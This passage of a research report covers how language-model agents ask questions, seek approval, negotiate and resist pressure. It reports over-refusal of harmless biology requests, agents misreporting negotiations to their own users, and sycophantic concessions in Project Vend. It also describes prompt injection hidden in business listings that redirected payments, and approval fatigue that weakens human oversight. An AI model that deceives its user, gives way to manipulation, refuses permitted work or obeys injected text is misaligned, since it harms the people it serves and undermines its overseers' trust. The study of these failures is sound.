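In other tests, some models refuse too often. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of harmless biology requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%, though these figures come from only 12 requests, each repeated five times. Three models from other companies refused at most 0.6% of the full set, which included riskier requests. A low refusal rate isn't necessarily better, because answering a dangerous request could lead to deaths, while refusing a harmless one wastes a biologist's time. Opus 4.7 was also the only model in AgentAbstain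 to do better at holding back than at acting (79.0% against 76.5%), which suggests that the same caution may help in one test and hurt in the other.

### What asking is worth

A self-driving car that is merging can't ask the driver behind whether they will slow down, so it has to edge over and watch how they react. A language-model agent can usually ask its user, and a single answer may settle the matter.

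*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much asking questions helps on 100 tasks based on freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent started with an incomplete request and could question a simulated client before writing any code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without asking anything, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when it received all the requirements at the start. Of the nine models that could ask questions, GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 67%.

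Those agents had instructions to clarify the request first. Agents do much worse when they have to notice for themselves that something is missing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed several important details from each task or made them unclear, and the agent could discover most of these gaps only after starting work. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had full information, but only 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask. Its questions covered 61.2% of the gaps, and 54.3% of the questions were relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex's questions covered only 14.0% of the gaps, and its success rate fell from 86.0% to 5.3%.

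Telling an agent to ask more questions can replace one error with another. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave agents either a full description of a software bug or a vague summary, and varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions.

| Model | Instructions | Asked needlessly | Failed to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | May ask | 0% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Asking is critical | 36% | 10% |
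| Claude Sonnet 4 | May ask | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Asking is critical | 3% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Asking is critical | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Either | 0% | 100% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer errors of both kinds when the researchers encouraged it more. In a separate test that required agents to ask questions, doing so raised their success rate on vague tasks by up to 74%. These models are old, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues note that their simulated user may have been more cooperative than a real one.

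Newer agents still waste many of their questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for someone. Of the 609 questions these agents asked, 53% were about something the user had already said, and only 24% were about something the user had left out.

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, propose charging agents for the attention they take up. The cost of a conversation is

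A = Σ (1 + e + w)

The sum is over the agent's questions, where *e* is how hard a question is to read and *w* is how avoidable it was, both from 0 to 1. If a customer has only one order, asking them to confirm which order they mean might have an *e* of 0.1 and a *w* of 0.9, giving an effort score of 2. Asking whether they would accept a particular replacement might have an *e* of 0.2 and a *w* of 0.1, giving a score of 1.3. When people compared conversations with the same number of questions, their judgments of which took more effort matched this measure 75% of the time.

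Without a limit on questions, agents asked an average of 2.84 per customer-service task. Limits of one to three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 36–73%, but the agents performed slightly worse, keeping 86–94% of their score on the tasks. Whether a limit is worthwhile depends on how much users mind the interruptions and how much a failed task harms them.

### Do users read what they approve?

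Many agents ask for permission before each risky step. This protects users only if they read the requests, and there is now good evidence that they often don't.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users to approve commands one at a time. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't show that users were careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

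The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. The people who reached 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers, which would explain some of the decline. Anthropic also had a reason to publish these results, since it was replacing most approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. When the check blocks something in normal use, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user, so the system combines a monitor with a form of recovery.

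Reports of real accidents support the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 cases the user had turned approvals off, and in 31 the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do. Some users who turn approvals off would otherwise face hundreds of requests per session.

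Users' approvals can also mislead an agent that learns from them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. Some systems use past approvals to decide what to allow in future, so if people approve because they are tired of questions, these systems will treat that as acceptance of the risks. This is the reward-inference problem described earlier, applied to approval clicks rather than steering.

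People read some approval requests. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans come up less often than commands and may be easier to judge. This suggests that an agent should save its questions for decisions the user understands and cares about.

### When the agent misjudges the user

The main argument for deferring to the user is that an agent can be wrong about what people want and may not detect the error. Earlier comparisons found that simulated users often behave differently from real ones, and agents trained on simulated users could learn the same mistakes.

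In the account example, suppose that cancelling the renewal saves the user $20 in bank fees if they don't need the subscription, but costs them $200 if they do. If the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that they don't need it, cancelling without asking has an expected value of 0.9 × $20 − 0.1 × $200 = −$2. If the user would answer correctly and being interrupted is as bad for them as losing $1, asking first has an expected value of 0.9 × $20 − $1 = $17.

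Now suppose the agent is overconfident and puts the chance at 99.9%. It calculates that cancelling is worth $19.78 and asking $18.98, so it cancels. If the true chance is 90%, cancelling has an expected loss of $2, while asking has an expected gain of $17. A designer who knows that the agent misjudges people can prevent this by requiring it to ask whenever a mistake would be expensive, however confident it is.

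But the value of asking depends on how carefully the user checks the agent's work. If they catch only 13.6% of its mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did, and approve everything else, the expected value of asking is 18 − 0.1 × 0.864 × 200 − 1, or about −$0.28, which is slightly worse than leaving the subscription alone.

For asking to help, the user also needs to have something useful to say. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had agents bargain on behalf of simulated users. Agents that could consult a responsive user earned 13.7% more on average than agents that worked alone from a written description of the user's preferences. The gain disappeared when the user only sent replies such as "I'll leave it to you".

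Sometimes the user doesn't answer in time. If the agent can cancel the renewal until midnight, it can ask in the morning and wait, because the safety value stays at 100 until the deadline. After that, waiting puts the balance at risk, but the agent still doesn't know whether the user needs the subscription. The best fallback is one the user can reverse, such as pausing the subscription and sending a message that explains how to restart it.

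## How well do language-model agents anticipate the other side in negotiation?

Suppose a seller paid 60 for an item and a buyer would pay up to 100 for it. Any price in between benefits both and determines how they split the total gain of 40. At 80, each gains 20. Neither knows the other's limit, so each has to infer it from the other's offers, and every offer changes what the other side does next.

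A seller can gain by opening high if the buyer's agent treats the opening price as evidence of the seller's cost. Suppose the item is worth 100 to the buyer, whose agent has one offer left and thinks the seller's cost is equally likely to be 60 or 80. Only a low-cost seller would accept 68, so that offer has an expected gain of half of 32, or 16. Either seller would accept 85, for a gain of 15, so the agent offers 68. But suppose high-cost sellers open at 95 in 80% of cases and low-cost sellers in 40%. After an opening of 95, the probability of the higher cost rises to two thirds, the expected gain from offering 68 falls to 10.7, and the agent offers 85 instead. A seller whose cost is 60 therefore gains 25 by opening at 95, rather than 8. If every low-cost seller did this, the agent could infer little from the opening and would go back to offering 68.

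A seller's concessions also affect how far the buyer expects the price to fall. If the seller comes down from 95 to 87, then to 83 and 81, each cut is half the size of the last. A buyer who extends the pattern expects the price to settle at about 79 and has little reason to hold out. If the seller goes from 95 to 87 to 79 instead, the buyer may wait for 71.

When a negotiation has a deadline, it matters who makes the last offer. Suppose both sides know that the seller will accept no less than 60 and the buyer will pay no more than 100, and each round of delay cuts a deal's value to them by a quarter. A buyer who makes the last offer can propose just over 60 and gain nearly 40. One round earlier, waiting for that deal is worth about 30 to the buyer, so the seller has to offer a price of about 70. If the seller makes the last offer, the buyer has to offer about 90 the round before.

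An agent can also bargain without such reasoning, for example by always opening at the same figure and then splitting the difference. Either approach can lead to a price of 80, so the price alone often doesn't show which one the agent used.

### How much does a weaker agent lose?

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models bargain over 50 real products, drawn from a set of electronic devices, vehicles and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for up to 30 rounds. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, where the right result is no deal.

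To measure how much money a weaker agent loses, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 bargain with itself as a baseline, then replaced one side with GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen models. The weaker buyers paid about 2% more than the baseline. The weaker sellers received an average of 9.5% less, and GPT-3.5 as the seller received 14.1% less.

These percentages understate the harm because they are shares of the price. In the 60/100 bargain, a seller who receives 14.1% less than 90 gets about 77, so the profit falls from 30 to 17. But the figures come from only 39 negotiations, with an average price of over $1.4 million, so they mostly describe expensive homes.

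The choice of seller model affected the discount more than the choice of buyer model. Average discounts differed by 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers facing a GPT-3.5 seller, and by 14.9 points between the best and worst sellers facing a GPT-3.5 buyer. OpenAI's o3 was the best at defending its price but closed relatively few deals. GPT-4.1, which adjusted to the buyer's budget, made the most profit overall, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5.

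Zhu, Sun and colleagues also found four kinds of failure:

- **Broken limits.** Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller. Six of the nine models kept their rate of overspending below 3%.
- **Overpayment.** Some buyers with large budgets revealed them when the seller asked, and then accepted a price above the retail price.
- **Deadlock.** Some buyers kept asking for a discount until the 30 rounds ran out, although the seller had already stated a final price.
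- **Early settlement.** Buyers with more money bargained less. The average discount was nearly 9 points larger at one end of the budget range than at the other.

The last two suggest that the agents weren't reasoning much about the seller. A buyer's budget doesn't show how low the seller would go, so it is a poor reason to stop bargaining. The deadlocked buyers kept expecting a concession that the evidence had ruled out, much as the highway planner kept predicting that the driver ahead would speed up.

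Most of these models are now old, and some were weak even in 2025. The study also gave them only simple instructions, so it shows how they behave by default more than how well they could bargain.

### Opening at 50, whatever the cost

*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, December 2025) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one experiment, each of these two played 100 games against a copy of itself. The seller's cost was a random number between 20 and 40, and the buyer's limit was between 60 and 80.

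The opening offer strongly predicted the final price. With both prices placed on a scale from 0 at the seller's cost to 1 at the buyer's limit, the correlation was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. Ríos and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, a bias of later judgments toward the first number mentioned. But an opening offer can also influence a buyer who reasons correctly, as in the 60/100 bargain, so the correlation alone doesn't prove bias.

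The opening offers are better evidence of habit. Sellers favoured multiples of 5, especially 50, across a wide range of costs. On average, 50 was halfway between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit, so a seller who opened at 50 typically conceded half of the possible gain before the buyer replied.

In the next test, each model again played itself as the gap between the two limits widened from 10 to 90. Claude's sellers did better than its buyers until the gap reached about 50, and Gemini's until about 65. Both models faced the same incentives, so the difference probably comes from rules of thumb each learned in training.

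A model with fixed habits can still beat a weaker one. In a game where one player proposes a split of a sum of money and the other can refuse it, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 83 out of 100 on average against GPT-4.1 mini.

### When there is more to trade than the price

Changing the price only moves money between the two sides. To increase their total gain, they have to find terms that are worth more to one side than they cost the other. Suppose next-day delivery costs the seller 5 and is worth 15 to the buyer. Including it raises the total gain from 40 to 50, but an agent can find this trade only by learning what the other side wants. Bargaining over several terms is therefore a better test of whether an agent understands its opponent than bargaining over price alone.

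*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticPay, a negotiation test for language-model agents. Its 160 tasks cover online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals, with terms such as delivery speed and lease length. Some tasks have one buyer and one seller, while others have several of each. The score, out of 100, is higher for deals that are large, evenly split and quickly reached.

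The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 42.3. At most 8.2% of negotiations ran out of time without a deal, but the deals agents reached left 33–43% of the possible joint gain unclaimed. Each model played both sides, but facing the same model didn't reveal to an agent what its opponent wanted.

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result with exercises from business-school negotiation courses. In one, a candidate and an employer negotiate several terms of a job offer. Pairs of trained students achieved 87.4% of the maximum joint gain, two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96.0%, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80.0%.

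The team also had students bargain directly with GPT-5. When students sold it a property, negotiating only the price, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gain. In the 60/100 bargain, a buyer with that share would pay about 76. In a hiring exercise with several terms, the students took 53.8%, a lead small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5's advantage may have disappeared because hiring requires understanding the other side's priorities, but the students had also just received coaching for this kind of negotiation.

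Before choosing models for the main study, Zhu, Cui and colleagues tested whether 232 candidate models could recognise that no agreement in a property negotiation would satisfy both sides. Only 149 walked away in all six attempts.

### Does it help to model the opponent?

PieArena also tested whether agents improve when a program makes them think about the other side. Before each message, the agent updated private notes on the offers so far, the opponent's apparent limits, and how much the opponent seemed to care about each term. The notes had to separate the opponent's statements from the agent's guesses. The agent then wrote a plan for its next turn. The table shows the share of the maximum joint gain that two copies of a model achieved when they negotiated the job offer.

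| Negotiators | Without notes or plan | With both |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |
| Trained students | 87.4% | |

The weaker negotiators gained about 10 points, while the best had little room to improve. With only the notes added, three of 12 models improved by more than chance would explain. With both the notes and the plan, six did. So some agents needed help acting on what they had noticed as well as noticing it.

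AgenticPay's standard agents already write such notes, including an estimate of the opponent's limit and tactics. Removing this step lowered the score of an open model from the Qwen family from 30.9 to 27.4 with one buyer and one seller, and from 23.2 to 17.5 with more participants. Written notes may matter more with more participants because it is harder to keep track of several opponents at once.

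An agent can go further and rehearse the negotiation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, studied agents that bargain with the same opponent repeatedly. Before each message, their agent goes through four steps:

1. A second language model reads the earlier negotiations, summarises how the opponent behaves, and takes on the opponent's role.
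2. The agent devises five different strategies and drafts a message for each.
3. The two models play out the rest of the negotiation after each draft.
4. The agent sends the draft that led to its best result.

This is close to how Sadigh's planner merges. The method also adapts fictitious play, an older idea from game theory in which a player repeatedly chooses the best response to the opponent's average past behaviour.

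In the bargaining game, the seller's cost was 43 and the buyer's limit was 63. The researchers avoided multiples of 5 because other numbers made the problem harder for the models, which fits the habit of opening at round numbers. In a second game, players swapped resources that they valued differently. Two games, three models and two roles gave 12 cases, and rehearsal beat every alternative tested in 11 of them, though some margins were tiny.

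Giving a model more time to think was less reliable. It lowered the average result in four of eight cases, though some of those drops could be due to chance. Thinking longer doesn't help much if the agent misunderstands its opponent.

Rehearsal may help much less when an agent has no earlier rounds from which to learn its opponent's habits. When Liu, Gu and colleagues added rehearsal to their Qwen agent on a smaller set of such tasks, its score rose only from 24.5 to 25.9, which is within the normal variation between runs. Writing down an estimate of the opponent had raised the score on the same tasks by 4.2 points, with far less computation.

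Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that no single strategy in their games is best against every opponent, so an agent trained or instructed to use one strategy everywhere will do worse than it could against some of them. For example, a low opening offer works against a seller who always splits the difference but fails against one who walks away when insulted. The researchers also compared seven instructions, such as to be cunning, desperate or fair, and none consistently did best.

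Basic principles from research on human negotiation may still help AI agents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) describes an international competition in which people wrote and refined instructions for negotiating agents. The principles remained important when both sides were AI agents, and the winning entry combined a traditional method of preparing for a negotiation with techniques specific to language models. Some entrants also used prompt injection, which hides instructions for the other agent inside an ordinary-looking message and doesn't require understanding what the other side wants.

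### Changing how the other side learns

An agent that bargains with the same opponent many times can also influence what the opponent learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

Suppose a seller names a price each round that the buyer can only accept or refuse. The seller starts at 80, asks for 4 more after each sale, and asks for 8 less after each refusal. A buyer who will pay at most 100 and considers only the current deal accepts 80, 84, 88, 92 and 96, and gains nothing at 100, for a total gain of 60 over six rounds. A buyer with the same limit who refuses 80 and then 72 can buy at 64, 68, 72 and 76 in the remaining four rounds, and gains a total of 120. Each refusal gives up a profitable deal to get the seller to ask for less later.

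Jakob Foerster and colleagues put this idea into mathematical form in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018). An ordinary learning agent changes its strategy θ to increase its expected reward V(θ, φ), where φ is the opponent's current strategy. A shaping agent instead tries to increase

V(θ, φ + Δφ(θ))

where Δφ is the opponent's next learning step, which depends on what the agent does now. This has the same form as *R(a, h(a))* from the four-way stop, but the reaction appears in later deals.

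The agent that rehearses negotiations instead predicts the opponent from past behaviour and then tries to get the best deal in the current negotiation.

Shaping also requires an opponent that learns. Liu, Wang and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargain 20 times, each with access to the earlier conversations. In most cases, an agent's results were similar at the start and the end. If the seller in the example always asked for 80, the buyer would lose 40 by refusing twice and never get a lower price. A buyer should therefore check how the seller responds to one refusal before refusing again.

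### Agents bargain harder when a user is present

The person an agent represents also affects how it bargains. As the previous section mentioned, agents earned 13.7% more when they could consult a responsive user. Pan and colleagues measured this over 11,200 runs with seven games and eight models. Both sides used the same model in each run. In half of the runs, one side had a user played by GPT-5.6 Terra, and in the other half neither side had a user.

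Agents with a user made 5.0 offers on average, compared with 2.9 for those without. They tended to open more aggressively and concede in smaller steps. They also presented a preference as a fixed demand more often, in 17.4% of runs compared with 2.9%. One user called a goal "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent then told the other side that it was non-negotiable.

The gains were largest when the two sides only divided money, at 35.8% in a simple sale and 25.9% when splitting $100. Two games in which the players divided several kinds of goods that they valued differently showed no reliable gain. Those games reward an agent for discovering what the other side wants, so the user seems to have made agents firmer without making them much better at understanding their opponents.

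Pan and colleagues attribute the gain to what the user says, especially at the beginning. When the user answered properly only in the first conversation, the gain was 7.0%, about half the full effect. They acknowledge that this doesn't fully explain the change. Extra information about the user's wishes can't be the whole reason, because agents without a user received the same preferences in their written instructions. Perhaps agents treat a goal as more important when someone tells them about it in conversation.

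When a user was present, the agent also misled or improperly pressured that user in 14.3% of runs, most often by misreporting the negotiation. For example, one agent urged its user to accept, saying the seller wouldn't lower the price, although the seller had never said so. The rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and was still 8.6% when the user sent only neutral replies. The behaviour didn't earn agents more.

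Misreporting matters because the user in these tests couldn't see the messages between the agents and had to rely on the agent's account of the other side when deciding whether to approve a deal. A more accurate model of the opponent is of little use to the user if the agent reports something else.

### Claude sells the office clutter

Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a week-long market for employees in the company's San Francisco office, in which Claude agents represented both buyers and sellers. One aim was to test whether stronger models would get better deals. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* (2026) reports that 69 employees took part, each with $100 in gift cards. Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, their target prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate.

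According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, the agents handled more than 500 items and completed 186 sales worth over $4,000. Agents based on Opus, Anthropic's larger model, made about two more deals on average than those based on the smaller Haiku. Opus sellers earned $2.68 more per item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The average sale was about $22, so these differences are roughly 12% and 11% of the average price.

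Participants with the weaker model didn't clearly notice that they were at a disadvantage. Someone who sells a used item for $20 doesn't see that another agent might have sold it for nearly $23. A user can easily tell when an agent exceeds its budget or fails to make a deal, but can spot a slightly worse price only by comparing many sales.

Project Deal is better evidence about real users than the simulations, because people were selling their own belongings. But it was a small pilot among colleagues at an AI company, with little money at stake. Strangers negotiating over a car might watch their agents more closely.

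### What if the seller refuses?

A failed deal usually does far less harm than a crash, so an agent can bargain with a much less accurate model of the other side. In the merging example, where success was worth 10 and a crash −1,000, the car needed to be 99% sure that the driver would yield. Suppose a buyer who will pay at most 100 has an offer of 80 and considers demanding 70. Accepting the offer gains the buyer 20, and a successful demand gains 30. If a refusal would end the negotiation, the demand is worthwhile when the seller is more than 67% likely to agree. If the offer of 80 would remain open, the demand is worthwhile even when the seller is unlikely to agree.

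Liu, Wang and colleagues rely on this difference. When their simulated opponent is unsure what the real opponent would do, they instruct it to give the reply that favours the agent. This encourages the agent to try offers that might work and learn from the result, but a self-driving car that assumed favourable reactions whenever it was unsure would eventually hit someone.

They also prove a limit on how much errors in the simulated opponent can distort the agent's estimate of a plan's value. If the opponent has five turns and the simulated replies differ from the real ones by 5% on each, the estimate can be off by at most 25% of the range of possible rewards. That is a tolerable 10 in a bargain with a gain of 40 to divide, but about 250 in a driving problem with rewards from −1,000 to 10, which is too large for the limit to guarantee safety.

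Some bargaining mistakes have serious consequences. Someone whose lease ends tomorrow may lose their home if the talks fail. A signed deal can also be hard to undo, so an agent should be more careful about accepting an offer than about rejecting one. Ordinary code can block any purchase above the user's budget, whatever the agent believes about the seller. This would have prevented the overspending in Zhu, Sun and colleagues' experiments.

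An agent can usually withdraw an offer, much as a car can pull back after nudging toward a lane, but the other side will remember the offer. A buyer who offers 85 and then returns to 75 has shown that they could pay 85. In its planning instructions, PieArena tells agents to resist such a retreat by pointing to the earlier, better offer.

Much of what the other side says also can't be checked and doesn't commit it to anything, such as a seller's claim to have a rival bidder. When PieArena's agents bargained over price alone, an AI judge found false factual claims in about half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's messages. Offers and concessions are therefore better evidence of the other side's limits than the reasons given for them.

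Finally, both sides in a negotiation may run the same model, a situation with no close parallel when a self-driving car merges near a human driver. A developer could run thousands of practice negotiations against an exact copy of the opponent. If the copy, acting as buyer, always opens at 64 and splits the difference, a seller can open at 132 and get 98, leaving the buyer only 2 of the 40.

A copy can also mislead an agent into assuming that its opponent will do what it would do, even though the opponent has a different goal and different private information. For this reason, when both sides used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Liu, Wang and colleagues had a smaller Gemini model play the simulated opponent. Recognizing the opponent as the same model might also make agents less competitive. In one exchange from Project Deal, a Claude agent expressed delight that the goods were "finding their way to a fellow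 Claude", which its owner may not want it to care about.

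## Can people and other AIs exploit a language-model agent that gives way?

A pedestrian who knows that a car will always stop can step out in front of it, and a customer who knows that a sales agent gives in when pressed has good reason to press it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or give in to a user against the evidence or its instructions. It comes partly from training, because the people whose ratings shape a chatbot tend to favour agreeable answers. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) suggests that this training may also be why agents concede too early when they bargain, separately from any weakness in their reasoning.

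An agent that isn't sycophantic can still lose money if it has a bias that others can exploit, such as taking the first offer it receives, or if it believes a seller's lies. A model can avoid one of these weaknesses and still have another.

### Claude runs an office shop

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop began as a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, over Slack. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, restocked the shelves.

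The first phase used Claude Sonnet 3.7. Customers talked it into issuing many discount codes, and others then cited those discounts to argue their own prices down. It also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted them too, and Claude quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's steepest loss came from buying metal cubes and pricing them below cost.

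One employee questioned giving employees a 25% discount when 99% of the customers were employees. Claude called this an excellent point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It may have agreed with the employee for the same reason it had agreed to the discounts.

Some of the losses had little to do with pressure. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that sold online for $15, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. Claude did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. But Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it far too willing to grant requests such as discounts.

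In the second phase, the shop used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claude could now always see what each item had cost, keep records on customers, and collect payment before ordering. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic found that one of the most effective changes was requiring Claude to check prices and delivery times before it gave a quote. Better instructions also reduced unwise discounts.

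Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive. Cash told Claude that it had to approve all financial decisions and that every price needed a margin of at least 50%. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it denied. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and with either one the shop gave up the full price of an item.

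Counting only discounts therefore overstates the improvement. Suppose a shop sells $10 items and cuts the number of 25% discounts from 100 to 20, which saves $200. If full refunds rise from 10 to 30, the shop loses the $200 it saved. Anthropic thought the business might have become profitable despite its chief executive.

Employees could still talk the agents into bad decisions. While Claude was running a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for one option. Claude believed this and eventually announced that a colleague called Mihir was the new chief executive. Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters test the setups from both phases, and the reporters also found ways to get free goods.

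Project Vend is good evidence that people will press an agent that gives way, because the employees did so without being told to. But they worked at an AI company and were partly playing, so ordinary customers might try less often. The project is weaker evidence about which remedies work, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions in the same period, and the employees were also getting tired of asking for deals.

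### When does a model give in?

Newer tests suggest that a model gives in mainly when it can't check who is right. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports that models conceded in 35.5% of conversations about difficult puzzles they couldn't solve, but in only 3.5% of those about difficult puzzles they could. With reasoning set to the maximum, neither model tested conceded on reasoning problems.

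The way the user applied pressure mattered much less. Models adopted a claim 15.0% of the time when the user just repeated it, and slightly less often when the user made bad arguments or emotional appeals, so exploiting a sycophantic model takes little skill.

These results may explain why procedures helped Claude's shop. Claude could look up what a metal cube cost, but not whether a customer deserved a discount. Access to the facts isn't always enough, though. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) cites a study of an agent that assessed potential customers for a sales team. When a sales representative with a stake in the result contradicted the records, the agent nearly always believed the representative.

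The same paper cites findings that larger models and models trained to reason resist sustained pushback better, while training that aligns a model with people's preferences makes it give in more. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models also became more sycophantic when they had more turns, more feedback and more chances to revise their answers, an effect that a single-question test would miss. Under pressure toward a false answer, their accuracy fell by 6.3 percentage points on average.

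Making an agent more stubborn has a cost too, since customers are sometimes right. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) points out that a model that concedes less often accepts fewer false claims but also fewer valid corrections. It therefore uses signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they say yes. The usual measure is

d′ = z(share of valid claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

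Here *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. The table shows three imaginary agents that handle refund claims.

| Agent | Valid claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 40% | 1.53 |
| Strict | 60% | 10% | 1.53 |
| Checks the order records | 90% | 10% | 2.56 |

The strict agent loses less to false claims than the lenient one, but it is no better at recognising them. It saves money partly by turning away honest customers, much as a robot that stands still avoids collisions but doesn't reach its destination.

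### The first offer usually wins

An agent can favour a seller without being pressured. As the previous section described, opening offers strongly predicted final prices when Ríos and colleagues had models bargain with each other. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Microsoft researchers, found a simpler bias in a market with many sellers.

The simulated market had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an agent. A customer's agent received a request, such as a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating. It could search for businesses, message them and pay for an order, while the businesses' agents answered questions and sent proposals with prices. An order was worth twice the average price of its items if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. The customer's gain was that value minus the price paid.

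When the search returned the three best matches, the strongest agents came close to the best possible total gain. With an ordinary search, going from three results to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found.

Agents chose the first proposal they received 60–100% of the time and almost never chose the third. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The order of the search results made little difference to the strongest models.

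An agent that takes the first proposal loses out if a later one is better. Suppose three sellers' prices are each equally likely to fall anywhere between $8 and $12. The first to arrive costs $10 on average, while the cheapest of the three averages $9. A seller who knows that the agent won't wait can reply instantly and charge $12. Bansal and colleagues measured how often agents accepted the first proposal, but not how much more a fast seller could charge.

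The market's operator could remove the advantage of proposing first by holding all proposals for a minute and then showing them together. This would probably work for the strongest models, since search order hardly affected them, but Bansal and colleagues didn't test it.

The study did test deception by having some businesses make false claims or hide instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the strongest hidden instructions. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to manipulate, and hidden instructions often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. These models are all old now, so the ranking is weak evidence about the agents people use today.

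Sonnet 4.5 resisted deception but had other weaknesses. It had one of the strongest preferences for first proposals, and it was one of the models running Anthropic's shop when employees were still talking the agents into bad decisions. A developer who tests an agent only against hidden instructions could miss both problems.

### Playing the same opponent again

Repeated games can show whether a model keeps giving way to someone who takes advantage of it. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and other early models play ten-round games. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing.

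GPT-4 was hard to exploit. When an opponent defected once and then cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 never cooperated again unless the researchers had mentioned that players sometimes make mistakes. When they told GPT-4 in advance that the opponent would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. In each of the nine rounds when the opponent cooperated, defecting earned GPT-4 two more points than cooperating would have, and the opponent eight fewer.

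GPT-4 did worse in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. If they match, the player whose favourite they chose gets 10 points and the other gets 7. Otherwise, neither gets any. People often solve this by taking turns. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite against a player who alternated, so they matched in only half the rounds. GPT-4 scored 50 points over ten rounds, while taking turns from the start would have given each player 85.

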